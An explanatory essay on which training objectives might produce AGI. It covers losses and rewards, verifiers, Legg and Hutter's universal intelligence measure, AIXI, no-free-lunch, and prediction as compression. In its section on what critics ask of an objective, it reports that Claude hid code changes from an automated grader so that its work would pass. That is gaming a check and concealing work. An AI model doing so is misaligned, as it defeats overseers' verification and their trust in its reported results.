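# What training objective could produce artificial general intelligence?

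## What a training objective is and what is being asked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can do well, or quickly learn to do well, on a very wide range of tasks, including tasks it did not meet in training. The term caught on among computer scientists around 2000. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it appealed to researchers frustrated with projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could only play chess. George Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning has since drifted, and some people now hold that AGI has already arrived.

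A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, together with the data or tasks used to compute it. Machine learning already has general-purpose networks and training methods. Researchers disagree about which objective, if any, would make such networks generally competent.

### Three ingredients

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, divides modern AI into three ingredients, which are the architecture, the learning rule and the training signal. The architecture is the network's structure: how many layers it has and how its parts connect. The learning rule is the procedure for changing the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) after an error. This is nearly always gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the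 error, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. The training signal defines what counts as an error.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can learn to write prose or play chess with the same learning rule, depending only on its training objective. It learns to write prose if it is trained on novels and scored on predicting the next word, and to play chess if it is trained on records of chess games and scored on predicting the next move.

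Marblestone thinks that AI researchers have "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules, while the choice of training signal "remains deeply underexplored". *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019) lists the same three components as the ones that designers of artificial neural networks specify, but the judgement that the training signal is neglected is Marblestone's own. He called it a "personal hunch" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, and remarked that machine learning researchers tend to prefer mathematically simple losses. His hunch comes from a theory that different parts of the brain learn from different signals. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already sketched this theory in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016).

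Even if he is right about the neglect, simple objectives may still work, and one very simple objective has taken language models a long way. Not everybody agrees that architecture is a solved problem, either. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an alternative design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has spent years on. But LeCun's design also changes the objective, because the network predicts a compressed description of the data instead of predicting the next word itself, as a language model does. So the dispute about architecture is partly about objectives, and the three ingredients are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

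### Loss, reward, environment, task distribution, verifier

Most of the argument runs on five terms.

- A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong an output is; training pushes it down. Example: if a language model gave the word that actually came next a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, which is 0.69 for $p=0.5$ and 4.6 for $p=0.01$.
- A *reward* is a number that a learning agent receives as a measure of how well it is doing; training pushes it up. Example: 1 for winning a game of Go, 0 for losing.
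- An *environment* is everything an agent acts on and receives observations and reward from, real or simulated. Example: for a programming agent, an isolated computer with some source code and a command line.
- A *task distribution* is the set of tasks in training or testing, with the weight each one carries. Example: 60% mathematics problems, 30% programming, 10% web search.
- A *verifier* is a program or model that decides whether an attempt at a task succeeded. Example: a script that runs a set of tests on the agent's code and returns pass or fail.

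Loss and reward differ in sign and in how much feedback they provide. A model that learns to predict text receives a correction at every word, including the right answer. An agent that learns from a verifier may work for an hour and receive a single pass or fail at the end, with no indication of which of its thousand steps mattered.

For learning by trial and error from reward, or reinforcement learning, the standard objective is the expected discounted sum of future rewards. Samuel Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, sets it out in roughly this form:

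$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t)$ is the reward in the state the agent has reached after $t$ steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. Anybody who is after general competence then has to average a second time, over tasks:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{k\sim D}\left[V_k\right]$$

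where $D$ is the task distribution and $V_k$ is the value of $V$ on task $k$. It is easy to read straight past the $D$. Two teams with the same network, the same learning rule and the same way of scoring success have different training objectives if their $D$s differ, and a good deal of the quarrel about AGI is a quarrel about what should go into $D$.

### A definition, a test and an objective

Defining general intelligence or testing for it is different from explaining how to build it, though people often treat a definition or test as if it did both. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition distinguishes one class of systems from another, but it provides no procedure for determining which class a given system belongs to, or for building one. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a more careful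 scheme that grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman", but their paper also left a gap because, as Scientific American points out, it didn't specify which tasks to grade on.

A test is a procedure with a result, such as the "coffee test", usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Tests can mislead. Mitchell argues that a high score on a bar exam or the SAT need not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, since the machine may be reproducing its training data.

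Even if developers had a perfect test of intelligence, they might not be able to train on it. Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, considers the plan of defining intelligence, measuring it and optimising the measurement, and thinks it unrealistic. He borrows an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone starts with bacteria and breeds from those that do best on an IQ test. Every bacterium scores zero, so there is nothing to select on until something about as clever as a human child appears by other means. Clune calls such a reward "sparse".

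He thinks a second defect, "deception", is worse. A deceptive reward does vary, but increasing it step by step leads to a dead end. If someone had tried to invent the microwave oven by paying engineers for devices that heated food a little faster each year, they would have got better stoves. The technology came out of radar research, which would have earned nothing under that scheme.

Clune allows that training directly on a test can work when the learner is already close to passing it. This exception matters a great deal now because a language model that has just been trained on text, unlike a bacterium, already gets some of the IQ test right. Its score also varies from attempt to attempt, and a learning rule can use that variation. The bacteria argument is therefore much weaker against a test used as the third or fourth objective than against one used as the first.

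Evolution is the reverse case. Natural selection favoured reproduction, with no reference to intelligence in the criterion, and human minds came out of it anyway. An objective need not mention the thing it produces. (Whether this helps anyone is another matter. Gershman grants that all biological intelligence arose from natural selection and finds the fact "in practice not very helpful" for working out the principles.)

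### How developers train a language model in 2026

The largest companies publish little about this. Anthropic (2026) describes training Claude Opus 5.5 in two steps, pretraining on large and diverse datasets and then "substantial post-training". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including the prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. The system card for GPT-5.5 says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi publishes everything, so its report *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six models, is a better source for actual quantities.

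Training starts with prediction, which takes most of the computing power. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then continued with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, drawn from long documents, worked reasoning, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

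Developers usually train the model on feedback next. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, describes the common version. Developers first train the model to reproduce good responses to instructions. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. Increasingly, another AI model, rather than a person, compares the answers.

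Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes after that or alongside it. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The K2-Horizon team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included declining to answer). It then merged the five sets of parameters into one model, identified what that model still did badly, and trained it on demonstrations to improve those areas.

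This sequence built up in layers, and nobody derived it from a principle. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language models, dates the spread of human feedback to 2022, with OpenAI's InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, and the turn to reasoning and agents to 2024 onward. The order also varies. The smart-grid tutorial puts demonstrations before reinforcement learning, whereas the K2-Horizon team ended with demonstrations. The team's overview of the largest model's training also includes no separate stage for human comparisons.

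The team developed the smaller K2-Horizon models partly by trial and error. For two of them, it started the programming specialist from a copy already trained on mathematics, because that "worked better" than the plain starting point. On the smallest model, reinforcement learning on mathematics made the outputs less varied, so the team alternated mathematics and programming. Long training made small models prone to repetitive loops, so the team added another training stage, with another objective, to correct this. It also chose the mixture of pretraining text by predicting how each mixture would affect benchmark scores.

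The closest thing here to one overall objective is the table of benchmark results that the developers consult when they choose between recipes. Those results affect the parameters only through the developers' choices, not through a learning rule. The big companies probably work in much the same way, though they have not published enough for an outsider to be sure.

### What critics ask of a candidate

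The engineering works, but current practice does not yet answer the question, and a proposed objective has to withstand criticism on its own merits. Critics repeatedly make five demands of such an objective. Gershman's list overlaps with these, though he wrote it for objectives that an agent sets for itself.

A training objective must be quick to compute, since a training run evaluates it millions of times. Clune's plan of optimising intelligence directly fails this requirement because there is no agreed measure of intelligence to optimise.

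The objective must also give a usable signal from the start, which next-word prediction does very well. An untrained network with K2-Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens gives each token about the same probability, for a loss of about 12.4, and learning almost anything about which words are common will lower the loss. If the objective is instead to prove a theorem, the reward is zero until the first success.

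The objective also has to cover the abilities that matter. Gershman asks for "broad coverage of the goal space" because general intelligence is thought to need it. As an example of a gap, Transformer points out that language models have taken in every book about driving and still cannot drive a car.

The most familiar worry is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what its designers meant to reward. Gershman notes that an agent free to choose its own reward could make every state infinitely rewarding. Real cases are more mundane. Anthropic reports that in some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass.

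Finally, the objective must keep giving the system new things to learn. Clune argues that having a program play against itself isn't enough, because the world around the players never changes. Programs that learned Go and the video game Dota this way seemed to have endless lessons, since their opponents improved as fast as they did, but he says no amount of Go will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science.

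These demands conflict, which is why the argument has lasted. Automated tests of code are easy to run and give a clear answer, but they cover only a small part of what people do. Human judgement covers far more, but it is slow, and a model can learn to please the judges instead of doing the task well. Some people conclude that the search for an objective is a mistake. Gershman suspects that no single "ultimate" objective covers all intelligence, and that human minds are distinctive in their ability to make up new objectives as they go. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that any general intelligence exists, artificial or natural, because different abilities interfere with each other.

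### Five proposals

Those who do think the question has an answer have put forward five main ones.

1. Prediction is enough: a system that predicts text well enough must pick up the knowledge and reasoning behind the text, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task.
2. A single reward is enough, provided that the world is rich enough for an agent to need every kind of ability in order to earn it.
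3. Many checkable tasks are enough: developers collect verifiers for as much human work as they can, train on all of it, and count on the skill spreading to the rest.
4. The system, or a program paired with it, should generate its own tasks, so that the problems grow harder as the learner improves; Clune favours a version of this.
5. The learner needs built-in drives, a set of specific rewards for such things as play, exploration and company, like those Marblestone believes evolution gave to animals.

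Current language models are trained on both prediction and checkable tasks, so supporters of each objective can claim the models' successes. It is hard to tell from the finished model how much each kind of training contributed.

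## Formal definitions of general intelligence and why they cannot be trained on

Averaging over tasks requires choosing a task distribution, the $D$ in the formula for $J$. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the theorist Marcus Hutter proposed a $D$ that would cover every task. They began with an informal definition, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part mathematically.

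### The measure, term by term

They arrived at this formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, which keeps $V$ between 0 and 1 without discounting later rewards. The formula has no separate term for the goal because each environment's rewards already define one.

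$E$ is the set of all such environments that are computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Coin tossing is computable because a program can give heads a probability of one half without knowing which side will come up. Legg and Hutter excluded uncomputable environments because some have no finite description, and nobody could run a test in them. They thought this restriction mattered little because a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics.

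$K(\mu)$ is the environment's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces the environment on some fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a short description, because a program can print a zero in a loop. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

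Finally, $2^{-K(\mu)}$ turns the length into a weight that halves with each extra bit. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. They point out that IQ tests rely on it too. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives those four numbers, followed by 58.

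$\Upsilon$ is the earlier $J$ with $D$ set to all computable environments, weighted toward the simple ones. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter place it below an agent that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and acts at random a tenth of the time. Memory and foresight raise the score further. In one of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a reward 16 times as large. An agent that looks only one step ahead will usually stay at the bottom.

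### AIXI and its approximations

The agent with the highest possible $\Upsilon$ is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats each environment $\mu$ in $E$ as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, with starting probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation gain weight and those that ruled it out drop to zero. It then works through everything that could follow each available action and takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

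Nobody can build AIXI, because $K$ is not computable. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running every shorter candidate, but some never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. Without $K$, nobody can calculate the exact weights, so nobody can calculate any other agent's $\Upsilon$ either. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that even with $K$, working through all the possible futures would be hopelessly slow.

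Legg and Hutter suggest approximating their measure by replacing $K$ with a form of complexity that also counts a program's running time, such as Leonid Levin's Kt complexity or Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed prior, and testing agents on a random sample of programs. The C-Test, a set of letter-sequence puzzles graded by Kt complexity, had already produced sensible results with human subjects. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that working approximations of both AIXI and the measure now exist.

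A developer could therefore train on something like $\Upsilon$ by generating random programs and rewarding an agent for doing well in them. But short programs contribute by far the most to the sum. An environment whose description is 100 bits longer than another's counts for about $10^{-30}$ as much, so an agent could master it without visibly changing the score. Legg and Hutter make the same point about chess, whose weight is small. A realistic office or kitchen would take far more bits to describe than chess. The developer would have to hope that what an agent learns in thousands of toy worlds carries over to the real world, and nothing in the formula ensures that it will.

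### The choice of reference machine

Description length also depends on the machine that runs the descriptions. Suppose there are just two environments, A and B, and two agents, P and Q. P scores 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B, and Q scores 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B. On one machine, A takes 2 bits to describe and B takes 5. On another, the lengths are reversed.

| Reference machine | Weight of A | Weight of B | P's total | Q's total |
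|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 2 bits, B takes 5 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.078 | 0.128 |
| A takes 5 bits, B takes 2 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.231 | 0.041 |

Q wins on the first machine and P wins easily on the second, though neither agent has changed. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes every description length by at most a constant number of bits. This limit still allows large changes in the weights, because a difference of three bits changes a weight by a factor of eight, and the constant can be much larger than three.

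Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much harm a bad choice of reference machine can do. They take any computable policy, however silly, and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it receives no reward from then on. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a short description and therefore a large weight.

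Suppose AIXI starts out 99% sure that it is in such an environment. Total reward cannot exceed 1, so it expects at most about 0.01 from disobeying, and it will obey as long as it expects more than that from obeying. Obeying produces the same observations whether or not the threat is real, so AIXI stays 99% sure and never learns whether it was right. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

It follows that an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights. For every computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. In a game of predicting bits, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a strategy that is right only a third of the time, worse than tossing a coin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior under which AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limits on program length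 and running time, takes no action.

Pure prediction does not have this problem. When the task is only to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors, because the predictor sees the next observation whatever it guessed and can correct itself. But an agent's actions affect what it observes, so it can avoid the experience that would correct it.

Defenders of the measure reply that nobody would pick such a contrived machine. Legg and Hutter propose using only simple machines, and expect switching between two of them to make little difference for very capable agents. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they conceded that the difference could be significant for agents less complex than the machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but no one has defined a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank machines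 by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation does not converge. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translation programs to and from a trusted one, but someone would then have to justify the choice of trusted machine.

Another response is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that explores deliberately and whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. To do this, it must try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

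The defenders are right that a dogmatic prior is unlikely to arise by accident. But exploration helps the agent and doesn't fix the measure. P and Q swap places in the table however well they explore, and a difference of only three bits between two ordinary machines is enough to cause the swap. Anyone who used $\Upsilon$ as a training objective would still be choosing $D$ by choosing a machine.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

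The no-free-lunch theorems, usually credited to David Wolpert and William Macready (1997), are the standard argument that no $D$ can be neutral. They concern average performance over all possible problems, weighted equally. Suppose a learner has seen the bits 000 and must guess the fourth. If all sixteen four-bit strings were equally likely at the start, 0000 and 0001 are now equally likely, so every rule for guessing is right half the time. A learner that expects patterns to continue does better on 0000 but worse by the same amount on 0001.

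The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner is better than any other when performance is averaged over all problems. A learner would therefore gain nothing from training on an objective that weighted all problems equally, so a useful objective must favour some problems. Critics have also concluded from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to their measure because it does not weight environments equally. Under their weighting, a string that continues a pattern is usually more probable than one that breaks it. They accept that some other theorem might limit how well a computable agent can score, but they knew of none.

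This answer is correct, and it applies beyond their own measure. The real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds, and an agent that handles its regularities well can be very general by any ordinary standard. The theorems do not limit how broad that competence can be, but they also do not show which problems to favour, which a developer needs to know.

### Chollet's efficiency and DeepMind's ten faculties

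In 2019, François Chollet shifted the emphasis from performance to learning by defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, but one needed a hundred games to learn and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Legg and Hutter's agents also benefit from learning quickly, since they collect reward for longer, but a program that already contained all the right answers would score as well as one that had worked them out.

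Bennett regards Chollet's definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's. It also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly, and Bennett considers it equally subjective. He objects that both definitions treat intelligence as a property of software alone, although the same software can succeed or fail depending on its hardware and surroundings.

A simplified version is trainable. Let $S_k(n)$ be the system's score on task $k$ after $n$ examples of that task. Training can then raise

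$$J_n=\mathbb{E}_{k\sim D}\left[S_k(n)\right]$$

for some small $n$, so that the system improves at learning new tasks and not only at the tasks themselves. Researchers call this meta-learning. It captures the part of Chollet's definition that is easy to count. Prior knowledge is much harder to count, especially in a language model that has read trillions of words, some of which may describe the "new" task. And $D$ is still there. A system that learns new board games from five examples has shown only that it learns board games quickly.

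Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. This is more practical, since researchers can write tests for a faculty without calculating Kolmogorov complexity. But a faculty such as "reasoning" or "memory" is not yet a training objective, because researchers would first have to choose tasks for it, write a scoring rule and decide how much weight to give it relative to the other nine.

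Legg and Hutter had raised a further difficulty years earlier, when other researchers proposed building machines that would pass every established psychological test. Unlike a human who does well on an IQ test, a machine that does well might be only a collection of programs for answering IQ questions, and it could be "next to useless" at anything else. Training directly on the tests makes that outcome more likely. It is therefore safer to use the ten faculties as the K2-Horizon team already uses benchmarks, to help people choose between training recipes.

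### The argument that generality is the wrong target

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026) would give up the search for a general objective. They argue that humans are not general. Evolution fitted people to a narrow set of tasks, and people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is bad at chess by the standard of a modern program. If humans are specialists, a definition of AGI that copies human abilities is inconsistent. A definition that covers every task is unachievable, they say, because of the no-free-lunch theorems and because a finite supply of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each.

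They conclude that the best systems will be specialists, and that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Their example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on predicting the shapes of proteins with training and architecture designed for that one job.

LeCun had made an earlier version of this argument on a podcast in December 2025, when he called general intelligence "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. He called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and today's large models come close to that.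 As for chess, he found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, and Hassabis had conceded most of it. But his own argument is also weaker than it looks, because a system can be able to express a computation without being able to learn it. A programming language, for example, can express any computation but does not learn. Even if a network could in principle hold the right program, training might not find it, and the training objective is supposed to guide that search.

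Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. A system that could do or quickly learn most of what people do would be an enormous achievement even if it failed at nearly all mathematically possible tasks, so the argument from an infinite set of tasks does not settle much. The energy argument also assumes that tasks have nothing in common. Goldfeder and colleagues say that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments would have to show which effect is larger in practice. They also mention large models that send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, and describe this as specialisation inside a seemingly general system. If that counts as specialisation, training on one broad objective may produce the specialists without training each one separately.

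Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is a system's capacity to adapt until it surpasses humans at any task humans can do, and to take on useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast a system learns, much as Chollet does, but reject his use of humans as the benchmark. They leave "useful" undefined and say that the exact definition makes little difference to their argument. A training objective needs that definition, though, because deciding which tasks are useful, and how useful, is the same as choosing $D$.

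For training, they recommend self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the structure of unlabelled data, for instance by predicting a missing part from the rest. They favour designs like LeCun's, which predict compressed descriptions, and would use the predictions to plan. So even these opponents of general intelligence would use a form of prediction to give their specialist systems the broad knowledge they need.

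## The view that prediction is enough

Some researchers go further than Goldfeder and colleagues and argue that prediction alone could produce artificial general intelligence. They reason that a system that predicts human text well enough must have acquired the abilities people used to write it. The argument comes mainly from Marcus Hutter, who reached it through the theory of compression, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

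### Prediction as compression

A language model's loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The cross-entropy is the expected total over a whole text:

$$H(s,m)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim s}\left[\log_2 m(x_1)+\log_2 m(x_2\mid x_1)+\cdots+\log_2 m(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\right]$$

Here $s$ is the true source of the text, $m$ is the model, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens in order. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, so a token to which the model assigns probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. The loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

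A model's total log loss on a text, measured in bits, is also about the length of the text when compressed with that model. In arithmetic coding, a program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the token that occurred, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and so on. The width of the final slice is the product of all the probabilities, and any number inside it identifies the text. Writing such a number takes about $-\log_2(\text{width})$ bits. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the width is 1/16 and the code takes about 4 bits. A better model that gives each token 0.8 needs about 1 bit. Anybody with the same model can recover the text by repeating the divisions. Training a model to predict better therefore also makes it a better compressor.

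Hutter takes the connection seriously enough that he set up a prize in 2006 for compressing Wikipedia text. The theoretically ideal predictor, named after Ray Solomonoff, averages the predictions of every computable predictor $q$, weighted by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. Its total loss is never more than $\ell(q)$ bits above that of $q$. If the best predictor of all human writing were a program of a billion bits, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss would be at most a billion bits higher, over any amount of text. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff predictor, for the same reason that nobody can compute AIXI.

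Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter, tested the idea on real models in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress one-gigabyte files in chunks of 2,048 bytes. It shrank Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. It also beat specialised formats on images and speech, though its training data was almost entirely text. The paper's abstract gives 43.4% for images, against 58.5% for PNG, and 16.4% for speech, against 30.3% for FLAC. The results table gives 48.0% and 21.0% for the same model, which are still lower than the PNG and FLAC figures.

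Chinchilla must have picked up the regularities of an image or a recording within each short chunk. A tiny network trained only on Wikipedia could not do this. It compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the images. But these figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and counting them makes the compressed file about 140 times as large as the original.

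### What a good predictor has to learn

On this view, compression leads to intelligence because a model must learn harder things to keep saving bits. Early in training, it saves many bits by learning which words are common, and then more by learning grammar. Later, it can save bits by learning to calculate. In a physics textbook, the number after an equals sign takes several bits to encode if the model cannot do the calculation and almost none if it can.

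*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. A model that can predict the criminal's name just before the text reveals it, near the end, must have worked out from the evidence who did it. The mystery's author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, without ever making that inference, so predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

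This is a strong argument, and prediction also meets several of the critics' demands. The loss is quick to compute, it gives a signal from the first step, and human text covers an enormous range of subjects. But the "must" in the argument applies only to a model that predicts the name reliably. A real model's loss is above the minimum, and we cannot tell from the loss alone which bits it has saved.

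### Whether lower loss means more ability

If the argument is right, models with lower loss should score higher on tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports a nearly linear relationship between models' average test scores and how well they compress text from outside their training data.

Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found a close linear relationship between pretraining loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

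*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) partly reconciles these findings. Citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues, it explains that loss corresponds to ability across model sizes and architectures as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Changing the data breaks the correspondence. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) similarly notes that different mixtures of text can produce different test results with equal computing power.

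"Minimise the loss" is therefore an incomplete objective, because somebody still has to choose the text. That choice plays the same role as the task distribution $D$.

### The supply of human text

The amount of text people have written is limited, and the largest K2-Horizon model has already trained on about 17 trillion tokens. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) describe a growing sense among researchers that text is becoming the bottleneck, so developers will have to train on the same data several times.

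One reply is that models can write more text. This seems to conflict with the data processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory, which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. Finzi and colleagues answer that the theorem ignores how much computation the processing takes. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position. But AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, needed a huge amount of computation to discover good strategy, and what it learned went beyond the rules.

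Su and colleagues tested the reply on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They had one copy generate text and trained a second copy on it, without any new human writing. The second copy's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 73.9 to between 75.9 and 76.7, depending on how they had trained the generator. The differences between generators were small compared with the variation between runs.

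Meanwhile, the second copy got worse at predicting real text. The procedure did essentially nothing when both copies started with random parameters. So the generated text seems to have helped GPT-2 make better use of what it had learned from people, but it could not have replaced that learning. The best scores came from mixtures in which at least half the text was real.

### Every token has the same weight

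Cross-entropy adds up the loss token by token, so a bit saved on a comma is worth as much as a bit saved on the key step of an argument. Suppose that a proof is 1,000 tokens long and that one token, perhaps the choice of which quantity to do induction on, decides whether it works. Raising the probability of that token from 0.5 to 0.99 saves

$$\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.5}\approx 0.99\text{ bits.}$$

Saving 0.01 bits on each of the other 999 tokens saves 9.99 bits in total. A token's probability only has to rise from 0.900 to 0.906 to save that 0.01 bits. These small changes may only improve the model's guesses about phrasing, yet together they lower the loss ten times as much as the change to the decisive token, which nearly doubles how often the model takes the right approach.

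The training signal has the same imbalance. For a token with probability $p$, the push on the model's score for the right answer is proportional to $1-p$. The push has a strength of 0.5 for the decisive token, which has probability 0.5, and 0.1 for an ordinary token with probability 0.9. Together, the 999 ordinary tokens have about 200 times the decisive token's push.

The natural reply is that a model can save the ten bits first and then the one as well. Once a large enough model has made the easy savings, it will have little left to gain except on the hard tokens. Useful ideas also recur, so a model that learns how induction works will save one bit in each of the many proofs that use it.

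I think this reply succeeds as an account of the limit and is much weaker as a guide to practice.

If a model's total loss on the proof is 500 bits, the decisive token accounts for about 0.2% of it, and a developer comparing two training runs could easily miss its contribution. Reinforcement learning after pretraining helps because it can score the whole proof.

The blog post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* goes further and argues that models trained to predict data will never become superintelligent. Its example is a model trained to predict every recorded chess game, which has to learn how bad players play as well as good ones, and which openings were fashionable in the 1960s. The records take up several gigabytes, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, fits into 3 or 4 megabytes. The post concludes that at least 99.9% of the data is irrelevant to winning.

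The comparison slightly favors Stockfish, which makes up for its small size by searching through huge numbers of positions before each move. A model that has learned everybody's style can also be told whose to use, and the post's author acknowledges that asking a language model to play like Magnus Carlsen can improve its moves. The author also predicted that newer models would barely improve at complex, unfamiliar games and dismissed their success in mathematics competitions. He or she was less sure about FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard research-style problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the corrected version. That counts against the pessimism about language models, but not against the objection to prediction, because OpenAI also trains its models with reinforcement learning.

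### Whether imitation has a ceiling

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the source's. If the source is human writing, a perfect model imitates human writers perfectly, and it is hard to see how it could surpass them.

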